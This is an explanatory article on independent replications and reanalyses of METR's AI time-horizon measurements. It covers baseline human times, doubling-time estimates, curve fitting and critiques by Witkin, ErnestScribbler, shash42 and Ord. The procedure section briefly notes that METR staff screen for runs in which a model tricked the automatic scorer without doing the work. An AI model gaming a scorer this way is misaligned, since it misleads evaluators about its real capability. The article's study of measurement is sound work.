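# Independent replications and reanalyses of METR's AI time-horizon measurements

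## What METR measures and what an outside check can test

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Since March 2025 it has rated them by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

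METR's chart of time horizons against release dates soon became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a critique of the method, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law and that it helped to stir up calls for slowing AI development. They also point out that, unlike Moore's law, the chart plots a statistical estimate on its vertical axis rather than a physical quantity. The estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, how it timed people, and what curves it fitted to the results. Outsiders can question each of these choices, but not all with the same kind of evidence.

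### The procedure in four steps

METR begins by timing people on a set of tasks. Its original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST has 97 of them, all software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The other 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take between one second and 30 seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds). A medium-length task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and one of the long ones is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips (8 hours).

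Most of the people METR hired to attempt these tasks, called baseliners, had attended highly ranked universities, and they had about five years' experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of their timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is normally the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. One very slow attempt raises this figure less than it would raise an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on its researchers' estimates. The share of tasks with estimated times has since grown, and Nguyen and Fithian put it at 29% of the current suite.

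The baseliners, like the AI models, start each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results, therefore advises readers to treat a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

Next, METR has each model attempt each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper and six according to the current page. The model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Staff then look for runs in which the model tricked the scorer without doing the work. They also check that the token budget, which caps how much text the model can process and produce, was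 large enough. The time the model took isn't used in the calculation, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The third step turns these successes and failures into a success curve for each model. METR fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* the human time, the curve is

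logit *p* = α − β·log₂(*t*)

where logit *p*, the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number α reflects how able the model is, and β is the slope: how many units of log-odds the model loses each time the human time doubles. At *p* = 50% the log-odds are zero, so log₂ of the 50% horizon is α/β.

Suppose an invented model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time measured in minutes. For a 32-minute task, log₂(*t*) is 5, so the log-odds are 4.2 − 3.0 = 1.2 and the model should succeed 77% of the time. For a 512-minute task, the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance falls to 23%. The 50% horizon is 128 minutes, where log₂(*t*) = 4.2/0.6 = 7. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of about 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (4.2 − 1.39)/0.6, or roughly 4.7, and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes. That is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, consistent with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found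 in real models. The 80% horizon depends on the slope even when the 50% horizon is fixed. If the slope were twice as steep and the 50% horizon stayed at 128 minutes, the 80% horizon would be just under an hour.

The curve is an average over tasks that differ widely. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those task lengths were close to GPT-5's horizon at the time.

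Two details matter for repeating the fit. METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of sixteen times. METR also fits each model separately, with its own α and β.

In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. If the best horizon went from 8 minutes to 128 minutes in 28 months, it doubled four times, or once every seven months. To estimate the uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues used bootstrapping: they randomly resampled task families, tasks and runs from their own data 10,000 times and recalculated the trend each time. Release dates are used only in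 this last step. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the success curves are fitted without assuming any growth, so the exponential pattern comes from the data.

The procedure estimates both the *level* of the horizon at a given date and the *rate* at which it grows, and a check may confirm one and contradict the other. Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the rate, because a task suite that happens to be easy for AI raises all the models' horizons together, which affects the level more than the rate. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors called the long-run slope one of its most important numbers, but did not give the same importance to any particular model's horizon.

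### METR's own doubling times

METR has published several doubling times, which cover different tasks and years. In January 2026 it moved to an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It did not rerun the oldest models on the new suite, so it joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones to get a trend back to 2019. This is the hybrid trend in the table below.

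In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations, which used TH2, a set of much longer tasks. The doubling time from that update is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information.

| Tasks | Model releases covered | Doubling time | In months | Confidence interval | Source |
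|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 6.8 | 166–240 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| TH1, with later models | 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 6.4 | 162–223 days | METR |
| TH1/TH1.1 hybrid | 2019 to November 2025 | 196 days | 6.5 | – | METR |
| TH1 | since 2023 | 165 days | 5.4 | 129–211 days | METR |
| TH1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 4.3 | 107–161 days | METR |
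| TH1 | since 2024 | 109 days | 3.6 | – | METR |
| TH1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 | – | METR |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | to November 2026 | about 110 days | 3.6 | – | Faisal |

The choice of years affects the estimate more than the choice of suite does. If a study found a four-month doubling time for models released since 2024, that would be longer than either of METR's own estimates for those years, though it would look like a sharp acceleration beside the seven-month figure. The 3.6-month figure from November 2026 is not by itself evidence of a new speed-up, because METR had already measured a shorter doubling time on TH1.1 for models released since 2024.

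TH1.1 also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026 when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours, so few tasks are long enough for the strongest models' failures to determine where the curve lies. According to Faisal, the November update puts the best models' horizons at about a working week. A check that uses TH1.1 alone can show little about horizons that long.

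### Reproduction, reanalysis and replication

Outsiders can test these figures in three ways. A *reproduction* reruns METR's analysis on METR's data. A *reanalysis* keeps the data but changes the analysis, for example by treating the human times differently or fitting a success curve of a different shape. A *replication* applies METR's method to new tasks or to a public benchmark with human times added.

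A reproduction can catch slips in carrying out METR's analysis, but it repeats any mistake in the analysis itself. For example, until March 2026 METR's fitting code penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Rerunning the old code would have reproduced the inflated horizons. METR published its January 2026 doubling times before this correction.

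The line between the first two kinds of check is not sharp. Nguyen and Fithian say they reproduce METR's chart from the public data, but they fit one common slope for all models, whereas METR's headline method gives each model its own. That is strictly a small reanalysis. They then do a larger one, using a more flexible curve and estimating how difficult each task is for AI.

A reanalysis can show whether METR's conclusions depend on its statistics, but it can't test the choice of tasks, because every refit uses the same 228 tasks and the same record of which models solved them. If the suite's ten-hour tasks suit AI models better than most ten-hour work does, the models' successes on them are still real, and a better curve will only fit them more closely. Bootstrapping has the same limitation because it only resamples the tasks METR already has.

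METR's own estimates changed when it updated its task suite for TH1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. The method stayed the same and most of the old tasks remained, yet the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

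Only new tasks can show whether the rate holds beyond METR's collection. But a replication usually changes several things at once, such as the subject matter, the people who set the baseline times, the scaffold and the set of models. Agreement with METR's doubling time therefore counts for more when it comes from a replication than from a refit, but a disagreement is harder to explain.

The material METR has made public also makes reanalysis easier than replication. Its analysis code is on GitHub, along with the data for both TH1 and TH1.1, which list each run with its outcome and the human time for the task. Most of the tasks are secret, to keep them out of companies' training data. METR has published statements and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks). An outsider can refit every curve but needs METR's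 help to run a new model on the whole suite or to hire other people to time it. METR has also not published some details about the baseliners. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) asks METR for the data needed to test whether stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks.

### How an error in human times reaches the trend

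Whether such a flaw would matter for the rate is a question that a little algebra can answer. Assume that all models share one slope β, and that each year of progress adds γ to the log-odds of the best model on a task of any fixed length. After *y* years its success curve is

logit *p* = α + γ*y* − β·log₂(*t*)

and log₂ of its 50% horizon is (α + γ*y*)/β. This grows by γ/β a year. Since an increase of one in log₂ is one doubling, the doubling time is β/γ years.

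With β = 0.6, a doubling time of seven months requires γ to be about 1.03. The best model's chance of completing a task at the current horizon would then rise from 50% to 74% in a year. If the slope β were 0.3, the same yearly gain would double the horizon every three and a half months. The doubling time therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models. When longer tasks are only a little harder for AI than shorter ones, a modest gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. The identity is exact only with a common slope, which METR's headline method does not impose, but the common-slope version predicted held-out results best among the alternatives METR tried.

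Now let the recorded human times be wrong in a regular way, so that

recorded time = *k*·(true time)^*c*

Here *k* multiplies all the times by the same factor, and *c* makes the error grow or shrink with task length. If a model's true horizon is *h*, METR will report a horizon of *k*·*h*^*c*, the recorded time for tasks of that length. A doubling of true time becomes *c* doublings of recorded time, so the measured slope is β/*c* instead of β. The yearly gain γ is unaffected, so the measured doubling time is β/(*c*γ), or *T*/*c* if the true doubling time is *T*.

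If every recorded time is ten times too long, then *k* = 10 and *c* = 1. A true horizon of 16 minutes is measured as 160 minutes and one of 32 minutes as 320, but a true doubling time of seven months is still measured as seven months. If *k* is still 10 but *c* is 1.25, the 16-minute horizon is measured as 320 minutes and the 32-minute horizon as about 760. One true doubling is then measured as growth by a factor of about 2.4, so the measured doubling time is 7/1.25 = 5.6 months, whatever the value of *k*.

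ErnestScribbler worries that strong baseliners worked mainly on the hard tasks. Strong baseliners are fast, so the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest. By the same rule, *c* would then be below 1, and true progress would be faster than METR reports.

The wider the range of horizons a trend covers, the larger an error must be to matter. Between GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, with 110 minutes, the horizon grew about 3,300-fold. For *c* to be 1.25 across that range, METR would have to overstate times at the top by a factor of 7.6 relative to those at the bottom. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon grew only about 90-fold, so a relative error of a factor of three would be enough. The METR author who defended the long-run slope in the later note for METR likewise argued that errors tied to task length would hardly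 change a doubling time measured over so wide a range, but could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration of 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. In TH1.1, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have lengths based on measured human times.

By chance, a suite's long tasks may be easier for AI than their length suggests. The success curve then flattens, just as it does when the human times for those tasks are overstated. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by as much as a *c* of 1.26 would have.

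## Human completion times: uncertainty, failed attempts and their effect on the trend

METR fits its success curves as if each human completion time were exact. It treats a four-hour task the same way whether five people finished it, one person did, or a researcher estimated the time. Errors in these times distort the doubling time if they vary with task length, so it matters who attempted the tasks, how often they failed, and what METR did when nobody succeeded.

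### What the recorded times leave out

Failed attempts are the largest omission from the human completion times. Kwa and colleagues had 558 baseline attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. On the single-step SWAA tasks, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. The human times therefore exclude about half of the attempts at the longer tasks, compared with about one in twenty at the shortest.

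Leaving out failed attempts makes the estimated human completion time too short if the people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. Suppose three people finish a task in two, three and four hours, and two others give up after five. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours, but the median for all five would have been four hours if everyone had finished. The error should be larger on hard tasks, where more people give up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, makes this argument and adds that METR let the people it timed drop tasks and mostly stopped them at eight hours.

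Survival analysis, a family of methods best known from medical research, can use abandoned attempts. It treats an attempt abandoned after five hours as evidence that the task would have taken that person more than five. METR (2026), a note on the limitations of time horizons by one of the original paper's main authors, accepts that this would lengthen the measured times, but defends leaving failures out because baseliners often failed for reasons that weren't relevant. An attempt abandoned for such a reason is weak evidence that the task is long.

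The samples are also small. Longer tasks with at least one successful attempt have between three and four successful attempts on average, and people differ a great deal in speed. According to the same note, using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would have made the times about 25% longer.

The task contributor distrusts METR's estimated times more than the measured ones. No baseliner completed the contributor's own task. METR's main evidence of its length was the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited, and *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* discloses that both of them earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor says both were honest but was still uneasy about the incentive. This is one person's account of one task, but such an incentive would make estimated times too long, whereas dropping failed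 attempts makes measured times too short.

When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, it revised the human times of 26 tasks. But Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizons of recent models are much noisier than those of 2025, because there are few long tasks and their human times are more often guessed. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

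### Carrying the uncertainty through to the trend

The reanalysis that ErnestScribbler posted on November 29, 2026 tests how much these omissions matter. It treats the human times as uncertain and carries the uncertainty from small samples, failed attempts and guessed values through to the models' horizons and then to the doubling time. The code is public in a GitHub repository under the name ofir-reich, and ErnestScribbler says AI wrote practically all of it.

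| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on the horizons | Effect on the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Treat each human time as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Under 10% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Higher or lower by a factor of 2.3 | Under 10% |
| Take failed attempts into account | 28–47% higher | Under 10% |

The increase is only 14%, even though few people attempted each task, partly because a horizon depends on many tasks and their independent errors partly cancel. For a single task, if individual times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, an average of three attempts can easily be off by a factor of 1.6. METR's published intervals also already include a larger source of uncertainty, the chance selection of tasks for the suite. Because independent uncertainties combine as the root of the sum of their squares, a 14% increase means that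 the uncertainty from human times is only about half as large as the uncertainty METR had already counted.

METR's intervals were already wide. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was about 11 times the lower. Widening that interval by 14% on a logarithmic scale would make the upper end about 16 times the lower.

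Random errors should have even less effect on the doubling time. They flatten the success curves slightly because they misplace some tasks along the horizontal axis. According to METR's note, task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13 doublings. An error by a factor of 1.6 is about 0.7 of a doubling. If the tasks were spread evenly over the range, the standard correction for a noisy predictor would imply that the slopes are about 3% too shallow, and hence that the measured doubling time is about 3% too short. METR similarly reports that adding independent random noise to the baseline times hardly changed its estimates.

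A systematic error in the human completion times doesn't cancel. If METR's baseliners were all slower or faster than typical professionals by a factor of 2.3, the usual difference between two people, every horizon would be wrong by that factor. The estimate for Opus 4.5 could then be anywhere from about two to eleven hours. The trend line would shift by about five months, at the doubling time METR measured on TH1.1 for models since 2023, but its slope would stay the same.

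The correction for failures raises the horizons, as the task contributor expected. It could also have changed the doubling time, since people failed more often on longer tasks, but this effect appears to be small. Even if the horizon rose by only 28% for the first GPT-4 and by 47% for Opus 4.5, the roughly 90-fold growth between them would be about 15% larger, which would shorten the doubling time by about 3%.

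### Scoring models against the baseliners' own success rate

Human success rates, with failed attempts counted, can also serve as a standard for AI models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, objects that METR requires a 50% success rate at every task length, although its own baseliners did not reach that on long tasks. METR also fitted a success curve to the humans, which gave them a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. By that measure, OpenAI's o3 had already overtaken them, with a horizon of 110 minutes. However, the human success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The fitted curve has a slope of 0.38 and still gives humans a 22% chance of success at 16 hours.

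The post therefore proposes a human-relative horizon: the task length at which a model's success curve crosses the human one. For shorter tasks the model is more reliable than the baseliners, and for longer tasks less. With the success curve written as before, and with m standing for the model and h for the humans, the crossing point *H* satisfies

log₂(*H*) = (αₘ − αₕ)/(βₘ − βₕ)

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, but its success curve crossed the human one at about four and a half hours, where both had a success rate of roughly 36%. Measured by this crossing point, the best models' horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

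This measure can also grow faster than exponentially. The models' curves have tended to become less steep over time, though with a lot of noise. If a model's slope approaches the human slope while its α stays higher, the denominator shrinks toward zero and *H* goes to infinity. METR's 50% horizon would become infinite only if the model's own slope fell to zero, meaning that longer tasks were no harder for it than shorter ones. The post fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and compares it with an exponential using a score that penalizes the hyperbola's extra parameter. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon and 45% for METR's, where the exponential scored slightly better. The comparison excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that the result is sensitive to which models are included.

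According to the fitted hyperbola, models would surpass METR's baseliners at every task length in September 2026. The date would move to December 2026 if people could really complete half of the 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they could complete 80%.

METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5 after most of the analysis was done. The human-relative horizon rose from 440 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Opus 4.5. The author reported this figure in an addendum and cautioned against reading much into it. A commenter took it as a sign that the model's parameters, or the whole approach, must be wrong, and also disputed that the slopes follow a consistent trend. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but conceded that across all companies it was significant only when Opus 4.5 was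 included.

The jump occurs because the formula divides by the difference between the slopes for Opus 4.5 (0.40) and the baseliners (0.38), which is only 0.02. With these rounded values, the crossing point is about 240 billion minutes. If the slope for Opus 4.5 were 0.41 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, the crossing point would be about 260 million minutes, roughly a thousandth as long. No suite of a few hundred tasks can measure a slope that precisely. The choice of human standard matters as much. If people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

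The problem with using METR's human success rates is therefore more serious than any one absurd value. The human slope depends on how often people failed at long tasks, but METR let people quit and usually stopped them at eight hours, so the 22% success rate at 16 hours partly reflects those rules. The 1.9-month doubling time doesn't contradict METR's figure, because the two measure different quantities. The post is still right that a 50% success rate is not the same as human-level performance, and that nobody has established what well-motivated professionals would achieve on METR's longest tasks. Its author also calls for better baselines.

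### Who the baseliners were

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest criticism of the baselines in *Against the METR graph*, an essay that the online publication Transformer edited from a post on Witkin's Substack, Arachne. Witkin says we can't learn anything meaningful from METR's benchmark. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that about three such people per task can't represent software engineers in general, let alone humans.

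Witkin also objects that baseliners were paid $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they took longer. METR offered two bonuses to counter this. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task, and the bonus for the fastest success was the full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin thinks the speed bonus was too uncertain to matter for most people, but at $80 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, it was worth $320. An extra hour of work earned $80, so it was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of winning the speed bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With three people on a task, each would start with a chance of about one in three. Some baseliners probably did work more slowly than they could have, but the speed bonus weakened the incentive to do so.

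METR's own comparison on a small set of problems from its internal code is better evidence that the recorded times are long. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained that code. Witkin infers that the horizons are inflated, possibly by a lot, and this is true if the comparison is with an expert who knows the project. But METR's stated standard is a skilled person without context on the task, and in the same experiment the AI models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An employer considering whether a model can replace an experienced team member can still expect a much shorter horizon than the published one.

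Witkin is right that METR held the human times fixed when calculating its confidence intervals. Witkin predicts that intervals for the human times would be "enormous", and adds that nobody could calculate them properly because the sample is biased and some people did several tasks. The prediction about size is reasonable for a single task, but ErnestScribbler's 14% shows that random error in the human times adds little uncertainty to the horizons. Bias is a separate problem, because no interval calculated from a biased sample can reveal the bias.

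Witkin's main argument about the doubling time is that specialists would shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones. METR's recorded times would then be too long at the top of the range, and true progress would be slower than METR reports. The argument is valid, but its effect on the trend depends on how much more the long tasks are inflated. If METR's times were twice as inflated at the horizon of Opus 4.5 as at that of the first GPT-4, the doubling time since 2023 would be about 155 days instead of 131. For the doubling time to be twice what METR reports, the long tasks would have to be inflated more than nine times as much as the short ones. The gap between contractors and maintainers is roughly that large, but it would have to be almost absent from the short tasks, and Witkin offers no data on how it varies with task length.

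ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners completed the harder tasks, a bias that would work in the opposite direction. It could arise even if METR assigned the tasks at random, because only the stronger people may have managed to finish the hard ones. If the people who completed the long tasks were twice as fast as those who completed the short ones, the true doubling time since 2023 would be about 113 days. None of the variations that left the doubling time within 10% addresses this bias.

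One finding that Witkin uses against METR also suggests faster progress. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured times for short tasks far more than for long ones. Removing it would lower the early models' horizons relative to the recent ones, which would shorten the doubling time.

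METR gave Transformer no comment before the essay appeared. The January 2026 note by a METR author addresses some of the same issues without mentioning Witkin. The author concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. The author considered it most important to apply one convention consistently. Doing so keeps the doubling time reliable only if the convention works equally well on short and long tasks.

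In the comments at Transformer, a reader objected that the graph contains some signal, and that critics should predict what a better sample would show so that METR or another group could test the prediction. Witkin replied that people should not update on the graph at all, because the noise hides how fast AI is improving, though not that it is improving. ErnestScribbler's later results make it hard to maintain that random noise hides the rate of improvement. The remaining dispute is about errors that vary with task length, since some plausible errors would make the measured trend too steep and others would make it too shallow.

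Records that link each attempt to an anonymous baseliner would allow a direct test of whether faster people did more of the long tasks. Many people attempted several tasks, so an analyst could estimate each person's speed by comparing people who worked on the same task. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release this kind of data. It would help less with the longest tasks, most of which have no successful human attempt to adjust.

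## Few long tasks and other shapes for the success curve

Better estimates of how long tasks take humans would not make up for a shortage of tasks. In December 2025, LessWrong user shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours throughout the year, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. shash42 liked the idea of measuring task length, but thought that AI safety researchers, and probably investors, were concluding far too much from so few tasks.

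A few tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR published its original paper. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, although it succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. It failed all six of the suite's two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down. shash42's explanation, which is a guess, is that most of the six came from cybersecurity contests, and that Anthropic may have avoided training the model for them.

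The topics of the tasks are public, and many in this range are cybersecurity or machine learning problems. A company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar problems, and with 14 tasks, even one or two more successes would visibly change the estimate. shash42 worries that companies already train hard on these skills for commercial reasons, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work, but doesn't accuse any company of training on them for the sake of the chart.

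METR has checked a narrower possibility, that models do better on the tasks whose full text is public. Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone in the March 2026 note that explained the error in the fitting code. Most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench problems, which are all public. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run and Opus 4.5 in none. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry notes that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimization problem in general. The check can't rule out what shash42 describes, because a company can train on the topics of private tasks too.

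In the comments, one of the original paper's authors agreed that the limited number of tasks was near the top of the reasons for caution. TH1.1 then raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR, this lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated.

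### What the horizon adds to plain accuracy

shash42 also objected to the method itself. Using only each model's overall success rate, the lengths of the tasks and one fixed slope, shash42 recovered the same kind of trend as METR. It made no difference which tasks a model had solved. METR had found much the same: in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons calculated from overall success rates were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two.

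A commenter explained why. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the success curve is symmetric around its midpoint, a model's successes on tasks longer than its horizon balance its failures on shorter ones. The share of tasks it solves therefore equals the share of tasks shorter than its horizon. If the suite covers 13 doublings of human time, a model that solves 60% of the tasks has a horizon 7.8 doublings above the shortest task, and each further doubling requires another 7.7 percentage points.

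Steady gains in accuracy therefore make the horizon grow exponentially. The arithmetic doesn't determine when the horizon will reach a given length, as one commenter pointed out, so the trend is not the near-tautology that shash42 suspected. If the best models gain one percentage point a month, the horizon doubles every 7.7 months. At half a point a month, doubling takes more than 15 months, and without any gain the horizon stops growing. A METR employee, speaking personally, also replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got an exponential trend. The employee gave three reasons for the trend: the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, the models' raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, and the models consistently find longer tasks harder.

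shash42 had doubted the last of these reasons, because success seemed to fall smoothly with length only when the chart included SWAA, the tasks of under a minute. A commenter reran METR's code without them. Average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 for the whole suite, but length now explained only 51% of the variation between tasks instead of 83%. shash42 conceded that the eyeballed claim had been careless. A METR author added that the percentage always falls when the range of lengths is narrower. That is true, but it still leaves half of the variation among the longer tasks unexplained.

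Progress looks larger when measured by time horizon than by success rate. One commenter noted that o3 scored 66% on METR's suite, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%. Over that year, the horizon nearly tripled. The commenter doubted that the best models had become three times as capable. A METR author replied that people naturally break a complex job into several simpler ones, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time it takes. But the same author expected a doubling of the horizon to speed up work on much longer tasks by a factor of only about 1.2, because each remaining failure would take a person longer to fix.

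Another defender of the chart cited the six-year trend and exponential trends in other datasets. A critic replied that the AI industry had changed so much that the early years were little guide to the current rate. The 14 tasks matter more when the trend is measured over a shorter period. An error in the latest horizon hardly changes a six-year trend, but over a single year in which the horizon rose from one hour to four, an error by a factor of two could turn two doublings into one or three. The six-year trend therefore supports the long-run rate well but offers little support for any recent acceleration. Trends in other datasets can support the recent rate if they cover the same models.

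### Refitting without the logistic curve

Another commenter had already redone METR's chart without assuming a particular shape for the success curve. For each model, the commenter took a fine grid of task lengths and estimated the success rate at each length by local linear regression, which fits a short straight line to the tasks of similar length. The model's confidence set contains every length where the estimate is statistically compatible with 50%. Because this gives a range rather than a single horizon, the commenter plotted the median of each set.

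The ranges were somewhat wider than METR's intervals, and the overall trend looked similar. The commenter didn't report a doubling time, so the comparison is only visual. It still convinced a participant who had been skeptical of the logistic curve that the choice of curve didn't matter for the trend.

METR's intervals are narrower because the logistic curve has only two parameters, so every result affects the whole curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about one hour. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% after another 2.3 doublings of task length, at about five hours, even if the suite has few tasks near that length. Local linear regression would have to rely on those few tasks.

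The disadvantage is that very short tasks can distort the horizon. If the same model fails a few one-minute tasks, the best-fitting slope might fall to 0.45. The curve would then reach 50% at eight and a half hours, so worse performance would lengthen the horizon. METR's fitting method is especially sensitive to such failures because it heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 counts three times as much against the fit as one with a predicted probability of 1 in 10.

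Barry showed that this happens in practice. He changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped substantially, probably because it was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which left few longer tasks to constrain the curve.

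### Ord's constant hazard rate

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a long task consists of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the attempt, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute the task takes a human. Statisticians use the term hazard rate for the risk that an attempt fails at a given moment if it has not already failed.

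Let λ be the hazard rate per minute and *p* the probability of getting through *t* minutes of work. In each short interval the model loses a fraction λ of the remaining probability, so

*p* = e^(−λ*t*)

This is the law of radioactive decay. The probability reaches one half at *h* = ln 2/λ, which is the 50% horizon, and substituting for λ gives

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a two-hour 50% horizon has a 25% chance of completing a four-hour task, since it must get through two two-hour stretches in a row, each with a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which 2^(−*t*/*h*) = 0.8, where *h* is the 50% horizon, so *t*/*h* = log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is about a seven-hundredth.

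Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the exponential curve's ratio of 0.32, given the noise. He drew the exponential curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well overall as the logistic curve, better for some models and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. He called for a formal test but did not run one.

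Earlier results already showed some sign of a mismatch. A logistic curve needs a slope of about 0.85 to have a ratio of 0.32, and METR's fits for the models of that time all had slopes below 0.8. Ord noticed that METR's human baseliners did much better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so their success rate should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

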